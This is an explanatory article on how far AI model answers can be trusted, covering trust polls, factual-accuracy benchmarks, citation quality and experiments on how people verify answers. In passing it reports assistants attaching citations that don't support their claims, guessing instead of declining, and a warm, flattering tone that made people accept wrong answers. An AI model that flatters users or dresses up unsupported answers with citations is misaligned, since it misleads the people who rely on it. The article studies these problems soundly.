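Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance from Claude mentioned other sources of support, such as family, professionals or websites. More may have consulted someone without telling Claude, and the transcripts don't show whether anyone later followed its advice.

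### Why one poll finds 82% and another 30%

BestMoney's *Americans Are Asking AI for Money Advice* (2026) reports that 82% of Americans trust AI for financial information and guidance, but Gallup found that at most 30% had even some confidence in it. Opinion can't have changed that much in the few months between the two surveys.

Wording probably explains part of the gap. BestMoney refers to "information and guidance", while Gallup asked about "expertise" in managing money, which is a higher standard. In the FCA's survey, changing the question moved the result from 57% to 16% among the same people. BestMoney's methods note doesn't give the wording of its questions.

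The sample probably matters even more. PLANADVISER's *Nearly Half of Adults Praise ‘Superior’ AI Finance Information* reports that BestMoney surveyed 1,252 adults through Prolific, which pays people to complete studies online. These respondents are likely to be more comfortable with AI than the general public, and 58% of them had used it for financial questions. Gallup drew its sample from a panel designed to represent the whole US population, including people who have never used a chatbot. People who use AI tend to trust it more. In the FCA survey, AI's reliability rating was 26% among all adults and 57% among those who had used it for finance.

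BestMoney may also have left non-users out of some results. Financial Planning's *82% trust AI for financial information and guidance* reports that 50% of respondents used AI for financial advice some of the time, 29% most of the time, 7% all the time and 14% rarely. These add up to 100%, so they can't include the 42% who had never used it for finance. If the 82% also describes only users, it amounts to 48% of the sample.

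Both sponsors have a commercial interest in the findings. Edward Jones benefits if people prefer human advisers, and its head of wealth management told InvestmentNews that the gap between using AI and trusting it was good news for them. BestMoney earns commissions from the financial brands it lists, and its article ends by urging readers to use comparison sites. It therefore has a reason to want a striking headline, but no obvious reason to exaggerate trust in AI, which competes with it. Because of how Gallup chose its sample, its 30% is a much better estimate for US adults as a whole than the 82%, which is at best an estimate for people who already use AI for help with money.

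The FCA got different results when it surveyed a different group. In July 2026 it questioned 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools. It found that 86% understood the need to check an AI's sources, while 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output, so at least 24% held both views. They may have thought opening the AI's links was enough checking.

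Estimates of use vary just as widely. Quinnipiac found that 20% had ever used AI for "medical advice", but the Washington AI Network found that 28% had used a chatbot for information about a symptom or medication in one week. Many people evidently don't think of asking about a symptom as seeking advice. J.D. Power (2025) says that 51% of consumers had used AI for financial advice or information, but the question it displays beside that figure is only whether they had used AI to "find information or answer questions", so people who had never used it for anything financial could have said yes.

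Survey answers about trust can also be hard to interpret because of their answer scales. Quinnipiac found that 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI's information "hardly ever" or "only some of the time". But 49% of all respondents chose "some of the time", which could be a sensible view of a tool that is good at some subjects and bad at others.

### Cost and access

People can have good reasons to use a source they don't fully trust. In BestMoney's poll, 63% of respondents said they used AI for financial advice because of its speed and 56% because of its cost, but only 29% mentioned the quality of its information. Some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't afford or reach a professional.

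Someone who trusts human advisers but can't afford one has to choose between an assistant, a web search, a relative and their own guess. If the assistant seems the best of these, they can sensibly use it even if they tell a pollster that they have little confidence in it.

Gallup's results by financial situation partly fit this explanation. Among people seeking guidance, 14% of those Gallup classed as financially stressed had worked with an adviser, compared with 60% of those classed as financially fulfilled. AI use differed much less, at 21% of the stressed group and 15% of the fulfilled group. Age may account for some of this, because younger people use AI more and advisers less. Morga notes that the price of an adviser often deters younger people.

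In the UK, willingness to use AI rises with income. When the FCA described an AI that would review people's finances and make recommendations but leave the decisions to them, 25% of those in households with incomes below £15,000 said they would use it, compared with 48% of those at £100,000 or more. Cost therefore seems to explain why people go without an adviser better than it explains why they turn to AI. Embarrassment may be another reason they turn to AI, as 31% of AI users agreed that more AI in money management would spare them from discussing financial difficulties with another person.

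Some people won't ask an assistant at all. When the FCA survey asked what would make people more likely to use AI for their finances, 24% chose none of the listed changes, such as clear legal protection or a proven record of accuracy. The main barriers people named included distrust of what AI would do with their data (59%) and distrust of its information (41%). Some people who don't ask may be missing out on good answers, but experiments on underreliance wouldn't detect this because they measure only how people respond to advice they have already seen.

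## How accurate are quick factual answers?

Few UK adults in the FCA's survey had much trust in AI to give accurate information. That caution is much more warranted for some questions than for others. The best current models correctly answer 96% to 98% of easy everyday questions, even on a test designed to expose their mistakes. On questions for experts, two leading models without web search gave wrong answers about 5% and 22% of the time.

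### How the tests choose and score questions

Developers often report results on two tests of short factual answers, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. Both make the model answer from memory.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built *SimpleQA Verified* from an older OpenAI test. They removed duplicate questions and wrong answer keys, balanced the topics and kept 1,000 questions. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses the test, describes each question as having a single indisputable answer, often an obscure one. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score, called F1, is a kind of average of the percentage of all questions that the model gets right and the percentage it gets right among those it attempts.

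For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and business. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tried them on leading models to make sure the test was hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. Replying that the number would need to be looked up counts as not attempting the question. The researchers tell each model that no answer is better than a wrong one, and the main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

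These scoring rules determine whether guessing raises a model's score. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 20. If it guessed on those 20, it might get five right.

| Scoring rule | Score if it declines 20 | Score if it guesses on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage right | 60 | 65 |
| F1 | 66.7 | 65 |
| Percentage right minus percentage wrong | 40 | 30 |

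When a test counts only right answers, a guess can never lower the score. Jackson and colleagues argue that most tests of AI models work this way, and that this reinforces overconfidence when developers train their models. If a test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Someone looking up a tax threshold may need a much stricter standard. If a wrong answer would cost them nine times as much as a right one would save, they are better off with "I don't know" unless the model is at least 90% likely to be right.

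### The newest results

Artificial Analysis, the company that runs AA-Omniscience, launched a harder version in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions and still allows no tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The table compares two models from the original paper with two from the leaderboard in the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some of the percentages were calculated from the published scores, and the last row adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

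| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score because it was wrong far less often. Carbon's behaviour is probably more useful for most lookups, since people may act on a wrong answer but need only a minute to look elsewhere if they get none. A model can be too cautious, though. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, but its overall score implies that it got fewer than half of all the questions right.

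That 4% is Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. Fable 5.1's rate works out to roughly 69%, although the model was wrong on only 22% of all questions.

A newer model can give more right answers and still guess too often. The newsletter *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for right answers but 15th for avoiding wrong ones. Anthropic reports in the system card published with Mythos 5.1 that the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score.

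Even so, accuracy has improved quickly. The highest share of correct answers on the original AA-Omniscience was 39% in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 had raised it to 57% on a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 then reached 68% on the harder version. On SimpleQA Verified, the best F1 score that Haas and colleagues found in September 2025 was 55.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly. F1 is never lower than the percentage correct, so its F1 score is at least 14 points higher than the earlier best.

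Most assistants can search the web, which these tests don't allow. Google DeepMind (2025) measured accuracy with and without search on a set of tests called FACTS. Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both cases, 55% fewer with search and 35% fewer without it. Both models are now well behind the best, so these figures are better evidence that accuracy is improving than of how accurate assistants with search are today.

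### Why everyday lookups go wrong less often

Test designers want hard questions because they can't rank models that all score 99%. But hard questions make a test a poor guide to ordinary use. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models hadn't changed.

Suppose 95% of a person's lookups concern well-known facts, which the assistant gets wrong 1% of the time, and the other 5% concern expert details, which it gets wrong 22% of the time. (The mix and the 1% are invented.) The assistant is then wrong on about 2% of all lookups, a tenth of its error rate on the hard test. But more than half of its errors come from the 5% of questions that are hard. Recognising those questions therefore helps the person more than knowing the average error rate.

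*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about easy questions. It is a Google DeepMind test of 544 tasks that most people can do without special knowledge. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

Even that may understate how well assistants handle easy lookups. Kelly and colleagues built the test around questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Image questions also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and typed lookups don't involve images. But the test covers counting, reasoning and following instructions rather than memory for facts, so it can't give an error rate for lookups directly.

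The best models scored lower when they had to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues grouped the tasks into families of four similar ones, and counted a family as solved only if the model succeeded on every repeat and variant. The top five models then scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. Because one wrong answer fails a whole family, the top score does not mean that the best model gets one easy question in 13 wrong, which is how Rojas (2026) interprets it in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. For someone who asks a question once, the 2% to 4% error rate is more relevant.

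All five models also succeeded in every family on at least some tries, so many of their mistakes were intermittent. Asking the same question again in a new chat might reveal such a mistake, but probably not an error the model learned in training.

### Where the errors come from

A model is more likely to learn a fact that appears on thousands of pages than one that appears on two. If it has learned too little, it can still write a plausible answer because it has learned what answers to such questions usually look like. For this reason, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked models about small visual details in films, which people rarely describe online. For most of the questions, such as what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right.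 All three failed when asked what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a less famous film.

Searching the web can fill such gaps, but it can also lead to wrong answers when pages match only part of the question. *The Decision to Verify*, the experiment in which people could use both a chatbot and web search, included this question: "Which global investment firm recently committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025?" No firm did. Some pages described 2025 investments that didn't come from an investment firm, and others described investment firms' commitments from different years. Chatbots sometimes answered correctly, but more often they didn't. Participants saw the wrong answer "BlackRock."

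Questions like this are hard because, to answer "none", the assistant has to check the firm, year, amount and purpose for every candidate and reject them all. For an ordinary question, one good page is enough. The wording of the question adds to the difficulty because it implies that such a firm exists.

Another question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the misleading answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Mosquitoes as a group kill far more people than tigers, but the question was about one animal.

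The researchers had planned to take all their questions from Search Arena, a public collection of questions on which users compare two search assistants. They looked for questions where users had rated both answers as bad, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves. This suggests rapid progress, although they don't say how many questions the newer models could answer. Some of the improvement may also be luck, because an assistant that gets a question right only some of the time will look better on a second attempt if researchers select only the questions it failed the first time.

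Answers can also go out of date. When the experiment ran, Suriname was the country with the most forest per person. The underlying sources changed after it ended, and the answer became Guyana. An assistant that relied on its training or an older page could still say Suriname, and the older page would appear to support that answer.

### The lookups most likely to fail

Obscure details are risky because the assistant has probably seen little about them in training, but people can often tell when a fact would interest only a few specialists or the residents of one town. Recent changes are harder to spot because the person may not know that anything has changed. High test scores offer little reassurance about such changes. In the original AA-Omniscience, for example, fewer than 2% of the questions concerned facts that first became available in 2025, the year of the test.

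Questions about local rules are risky because pages about other places can look just as relevant. For example, the notice a landlord must give a tenant differs between England and Scotland, so if the person doesn't say where they live, the assistant may give the answer for the wrong country. Including the place, the date and any relevant personal details in the question reduces this risk.

Tax limits and other thresholds often combine these problems. They can change every year, they may depend on age, income or residence, and pages with old figures stay online. A small error also matters more here than in an oven temperature, because a person who is just over a limit may owe tax or lose a benefit.

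In the UK, for example, people could make £12,300 in capital gains without paying tax in the 2022–23 tax year. The allowance fell to £6,000 the next year and to £3,000 the year after. Suppose someone in 2025–26 asked an assistant about the allowance, got the 2022–23 figure and sold shares at a profit of £12,000, expecting to owe nothing. With no other gains or losses, £9,000 of the profit would be taxable, and a higher earner would owe 24% of that, or £2,160. Had they known the current allowance, they could have sold some of the shares that year and the rest in later tax years, using a new allowance each time, though they would have risked a fall in the share price.

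The assistant's only error was one outdated number, and the person could have found the right one on the government's website in a minute or two. If that check takes £1 worth of time and catches 95% of errors, it is worthwhile under the checking rule even when the assistant is right 99.9% of the time.

Large decisions also tend to depend on several facts. If a retirement plan relies on ten lookups, each 98% likely to be right, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are right is about 82%. The numbers to check first are those that would change the plan if they were wrong.

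## Do citations make an answer safer to rely on?

Checks like these would be quicker if the assistant always linked to the right page. In the earlier dishwasher example, a link to the relevant sentence might cut the cost of checking from $5 to $0.50, and the break-even error rate from 3.1% to 0.3%.

A link makes an answer safer only if the page exists and supports the claim, the person opens it, and reading it improves their judgement. In recent tests, most links from leading research assistants supported the claims beside them. But people opened few links, and those who opened them still accepted many wrong answers.

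### Does the page support the claim?

An assistant may link to a page that doesn't exist, the same kind of failure that has put invented court cases into legal filings. It may also link to a real page that doesn't contain the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) deals mainly with missing pages, and reports that answers in high-stakes fields are the most vulnerable. It also gives results from two tests of whether citations hold up:

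- On 100 PhD-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.
- On 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, an AI search service, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

The 65% is a score on a marking scheme that penalises errors, most heavily in medicine and law, so it doesn't mean that a third of the citations were false.

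Even at 94%, a report with 30 citations would have about two bad ones on average, and if the errors were unrelated, only 16% of such reports would have none. At 78%, the average would be between six and seven bad citations.

Errors can enter a long research run at several points. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces them through systems that divide the work among several AI agents. In one of these, Nvidia's AI-Q, a "researcher" agent receives short search extracts and ready-made answers from a search service and turns them into a note with numbered citations. Later stages can work from that note, so the agent that writes the final report may cite a page it never read in full. Some of the resulting sentences claim more than their sources support. Others are well supported but lost their citations along the way, so a claim the reader can't trace may still be true.

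The largest test covers news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC in May and June 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants, and their journalists judged 2,709 answers (BBC/EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | Answers with a significant problem of any kind |
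| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems, and without it the overall rate would be about 18%. "Sourcing problem" is also a broad category that includes giving no sources at all. The broadcasters made the task harder by asking each assistant to use the broadcasters' material where possible, and assistants sometimes wrongly replied that a broadcaster had not covered the story.

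ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed answer about China's exports, but many of the figures were not in either of its two sources. Perplexity gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK a list of 19 links but referred to only three of them in the answer. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of thorough research without supporting the claims.

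The tests behind these results were more than a year old by July 2026, when the EBU was still quoting the 45% figure (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Assistants were already improving in 2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% since its first round of tests.

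### Is the page a good source?

A link can fully support a claim and still lead to a poor source. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports one such problem, found by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). A well-sourced answer can also mislead by omission. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgement.

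*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) scored the 1,517 references that nine assistants cited in July 2025 when asked 30 questions each. Each reference received 1 to 4 points on each of five qualities: currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and objectivity. ChatGPT and Claude averaged about 15.5 out of 20, while Hunyuan-TurboS, a Chinese system, averaged 11.7.

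These scores can't show how many links were sound. A reference to a page that didn't exist got the lowest mark for accuracy and relevance, but it could earn full marks on the other three qualities if its title, date and publisher looked right. An invented source could therefore score as much as 14, above Hunyuan's average.

The number of links is also a poor guide to how much evidence the assistant found. When Ouyang and Narechania repeated each question five times, Claude gave exactly ten references every time, which they attribute to a fixed setting.

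### How often do people open the links?

Ouyang and Narechania also recorded how 12 university students used the nine systems. Although the students were told to study each answer and judge its accuracy, even ChatGPT's references, which got the most attention, had a hover rate of only about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Hovering over a reference often opens a short preview. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with worse references. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 12 students, and they had little personal stake in questions such as why leaves change colour.

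A much larger experiment found more clicking, but most of it came from a small minority of participants. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults four answers with links and four without. Participants opened at least one link on 26% of the answers that had them. But 189 people never opened any, while 45 opened links on all four answers and accounted for more than half of the cases in which anyone opened a link. In a separate study, 16 people talked through their work as they used ChatGPT, and they opened links on 64% of the answers that had them. Being observed may have made them more careful.

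Surveys show a similar pattern. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

Click rates on citations can understate how much people check answers, because some prefer to run their own search. In *The Decision to Verify*, a browser extension logged the pages that 199 participants visited while answering questions with a chatbot's help. About two-thirds visited at least one ordinary web page, but only 1% of those visits, roughly 20 across nearly 1,200 answers, came from the chatbot's own links. This may be partly because the researchers put a "Web Search" button right below the chatbot.

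### Why can an unread citation raise trust?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations reported less trust.

Readers may trust an assistant's citations out of a habit formed by reading human writing. A person who adds a footnote has usually had to find the source, and risks embarrassment if someone checks it and finds nothing there. The footnote is therefore some evidence of care, even to readers who never follow it. An assistant's link is weaker evidence because the assistant can add it with almost no effort and has no reputation to lose in the same way.

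A familiar news brand probably adds to the effect. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey evidence that trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. But the cited brand may not have made the claim. In the BBC/EBU tests, Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", although the cited *Tagesschau* page contained no such description.

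Trusting an answer more because it has citations can be reasonable. Links usually mean that the assistant searched the web, and assistants tend to make fewer errors when they search. But people in Ding and colleagues' experiment also trusted answers more when the links were random, which they might have noticed by glancing at them.

The lower trust among people who checked could mean that they found bad citations or that they checked because they already doubted the answer. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern with links that were real and mostly accurate. People who opened them rated the answer's justification at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 5.1 among those who didn't. The gap was larger when the answer was wrong, which suggests that reading the sources revealed some errors, though prior doubt may also have played a part.

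### Do sources help people catch errors?

Kim and colleagues tested the effects of sources and explanations separately. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right on half of them. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows the share of participants' final answers that were right.

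| What Theta provided | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. In their review of such experiments, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

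The benefit was modest, though. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right final answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 20% for those who had none. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links themselves may explain only part of the difference. Most answers from people who opened a link were still wrong, although the pages were mostly accurate. Blanchard and colleagues separate attempting a check from succeeding at it, and this result illustrates that distinction. Some participants may have skimmed a long page, missed the relevant line and assumed the page supported the answer because it was on the same topic.

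Some errors were visible without opening a source. In one explanation, Theta answered "yes" to the Brazil question, then gave the population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. Participants accepted these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Checking an answer for contradictions is worth the few seconds it takes, but most participants didn't notice them or didn't act on them.

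Whether the table supports giving links without explanations depends on how often the assistant is right. Assuming participants had behaved the same way with a better assistant, links alone would have produced more right answers than links with explanations only if the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, participants would have been right on about 77% of questions with links and explanations, and about 71% with links alone.

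### What happens when people can check anywhere?

*The Decision to Verify* came closer to ordinary use because participants could check answers however they liked, including by questioning the chatbot further, searching Google or using another chatbot. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot available. It ran on GPT-4.1, could search the web and gave links with its answers, but it was wrong on three of the six questions. The researchers regenerated its opening answers until every link worked.

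Having these tools didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. Most participants seem to have either checked or not checked out of habit. 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and the other 54 did so for some. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Yet 115 people said afterwards that they checked only in certain circumstances, often when an answer sounded wrong. If the wrong answers had sounded wrong, the browser logs should have shown more checking of them.

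#### Trust in chatbots

People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so trust made no clear difference to overall accuracy. If the chatbot had been right most of the time, the more trusting people would presumably have been more accurate overall.

People who trusted the chatbot more also visited fewer outside sources and were more likely to send it further messages, which means they were checking with the system that had made the error. The researchers treat trust as something people brought to the experiment, but they measured it at the end. Someone who had just caught three of the chatbot's mistakes might well have reported less trust, so part of the effect could be that catching errors lowered trust.

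Distrust also led to mistakes. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer whether or not it was right. They avoided some wrong answers this way but rejected even more right ones.

#### A warm tone

Half of the experiment tested the effect of friendliness. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Only seven people mentioned the tone when they explained how they had decided, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

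Warmth had a statistically significant effect when the chatbot was wrong. The estimated effect when it was right was almost as large but narrowly missed significance. The researchers emphasise this difference in significance, but the simpler reading is that warmth makes people agree more in general. That would help them when the chatbot is right and hurt them when it is wrong, and the experiment found no clear effect on accuracy overall.

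#### Other assistants and web search

Consulting other AI sources predicted accuracy in this experiment, while web search did not. Two details weaken the case that a second assistant is a better check than web search.

The researchers found that people who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate than people who consulted fewer, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more than usual. This suggests that the higher accuracy partly reflects the kind of person who uses several assistants. Visits to AI sources also predicted accuracy more clearly when the first chatbot was right than when it was wrong, so consulting another assistant may have done more to reassure doubters than to expose mistakes.

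The questions were also unusually hard to check by web search. For each one, the researchers gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer they had found in search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several websites call the elephants the first. Someone who heard "elephants" from the chatbot could easily find a page that agreed. The researchers think many participants treated one such page as enough confirmation. A search should work better for an ordinary question, where most pages are right.

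People more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did better when the chatbot was wrong, even though they checked no more often than others. They may have been better at weighing what they found.

The sample may be unusual, because most people who started the study dropped out when they learned they had to install the tracking extension. Those who stayed were probably more relaxed about technology than average.

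### Is it better to show a passage or an explanation?

Most links lead to a whole page, and finding the right sentence takes time. An assistant could instead show the relevant passages or an AI-written explanation of whether the source supports the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options in a study of 162 people, who judged 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full articles, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched each answer, and a third group had an AI-written explanation.

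The acceptance rates below follow from the averages that Irons and colleagues published.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 86% |
| Three passages | 33 | 84% | 19% | 83% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% | 81% |

The overall scores are close enough that the differences could be chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. People shown AI explanations accepted most of the wrong answers, while people shown passages rejected about one right answer in six. All three groups were about equally confident.

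Which is better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the AI is right on 95 of 100 answers and people behave as they did in the experiment. With explanations, they would accept three wrong answers and reject two right ones. With passages, they would accept only one wrong answer but reject 15 right ones. Passages would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a question about a pension transfer, but probably not for one about a dishwasher's noise level.

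The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they actually used the same model that had produced the answers and instructed it to justify them. It still sometimes produced objections to a wrong answer, but it mostly produced arguments for the answers. An AI instructed to look for errors, or to give the case for and against each answer, might do much better.

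People given passages, explanations or the full article were about equally accurate on simple answers, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, those with the full article did significantly better than those with explanations, and somewhat better than those with passages. A passage can leave out information the reader needs. For example, three paragraphs of a pension's rules may confirm everything in a summary but omit an important exception.

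### What should a reader check?

The most basic check is whether the cited page contains the claim. For a number, a quick search of the page can be enough. If the claim isn't there, it may still be true, because an assistant can attach the wrong link to a correct statement. The reader should look for another source rather than assume the claim is false. The same applies if the link is dead or a paywall blocks the page.

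The cited page also has to be current. In the BBC/EBU tests, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, where the toll kept changing. An early news report could support a toll that was already out of date.

Readers have the most trouble judging whether a cited page applies to the question. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* did worst when asked what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot answered 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, but the right answer was 2009, when France recognised it as a basic right. A page about Estonia's law could be real, accurate and easy to find, but it would answer a slightly different question.

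The same thing can happen with the earlier fund, whose fee the assistant gave as 0.5% instead of 1.5%. The fund's website might list both fees for different classes of shares, with the 0.5% fee only for people who invest at least $1 million. Someone who searched the page for "0.5%" would find it and might stop there.

A reader who follows a link and reads it carefully is still checking only the page the assistant chose. If websites disagree, the assistant may have picked one that supports its answer, as in the elephant example. For a claim that matters, the reader should also look for the document that settles it, such as the fund's fee schedule for the exact shares they would buy.

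## Do people check more when more is at stake?

Some people say they check an assistant's answers more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. Several teams have tested this by changing what people could win or lose. In three sets of experiments, people with more at stake rejected more of an AI's wrong answers but still accepted many. In a fourth, smaller set, they took longer to decide and accepted more wrong answers.

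*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the clearest figures. It reports three studies with 1,372 people, but only one varied the payment. The table covers only the studies in which the stakes changed.

| Experiment | People | Task | Lower stakes | Higher stakes | Effect of higher stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 114 | Find the exit of a maze | $0.01 per correct maze | $0.50 per correct maze | Accepted fewer wrong answers |
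| Shaw and Nave | 450 | Solve reasoning puzzles | No bonus or feedback | $0.20 and entry in a $20 lottery per right answer, plus feedback | Rejected 42% of wrong answers instead of 20% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 2,508 in three studies | Recall small details from films | No bonus or penalty | $0.10 gained or lost per answer | Gave more right answers, and asked the AI less often when they had the choice |
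| Johnson | 52 | Diagnose imaginary creatures | £1.50 bonus, mild disease | £4.50 bonus, deadly disease | Took longer and accepted more wrong answers |

None of these experiments recorded whether people looked anything up elsewhere. They show whether people resisted wrong answers, which is the purpose of checking, but not how.

### Puzzles that people can check themselves

In the maze experiment, the AI suggested an exit, and half of the participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. Everyone solved some mazes for a cent each and others for 50 cents each. They accepted wrong exits less often when the pay was higher, but seeing the route had more than twice as large an effect on the scale of the researchers' statistical model.

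In another of their studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the route blue from the point where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. So when only cents are at stake, making errors easy to see may help more than raising the reward.

Shaw and Nave used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

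The 42% and 20% in the table cover only cases where people had consulted the chatbot. The group with a bonus and feedback also followed correct advice slightly more often than the other group, 92% of the time compared with 88%. They were 1.6 times as likely to follow correct advice as wrong advice, while the other group was 1.1 times as likely. They had become better at telling good answers from bad ones, not just warier.

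It's unclear how much of this was due to the money, because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback. Anyone who learns that their first answer was wrong has good reason to distrust the chatbot and their own first thoughts, even without a bonus.

The bonus and feedback also helped people when they worked without the chatbot. Each participant solved one puzzle this way, and accuracy was 64% among those who got the bonus and feedback, compared with 42% among those who didn't. On puzzles where the chatbot gave wrong answers, accuracy was 46% and 31%, so even the group with the bonus and feedback did worse with a misleading chatbot than with none. The bonus and feedback seem to have improved people's reasoning in general, but they didn't stop the chatbot's wrong answers from influencing them.

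Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender", and they count it whenever someone consulted the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer. In their first study, which offered no bonus, people did this about 80% of the time. But people working alone got 54% of these puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer, so some of those who "surrendered" would have made the mistake anyway.

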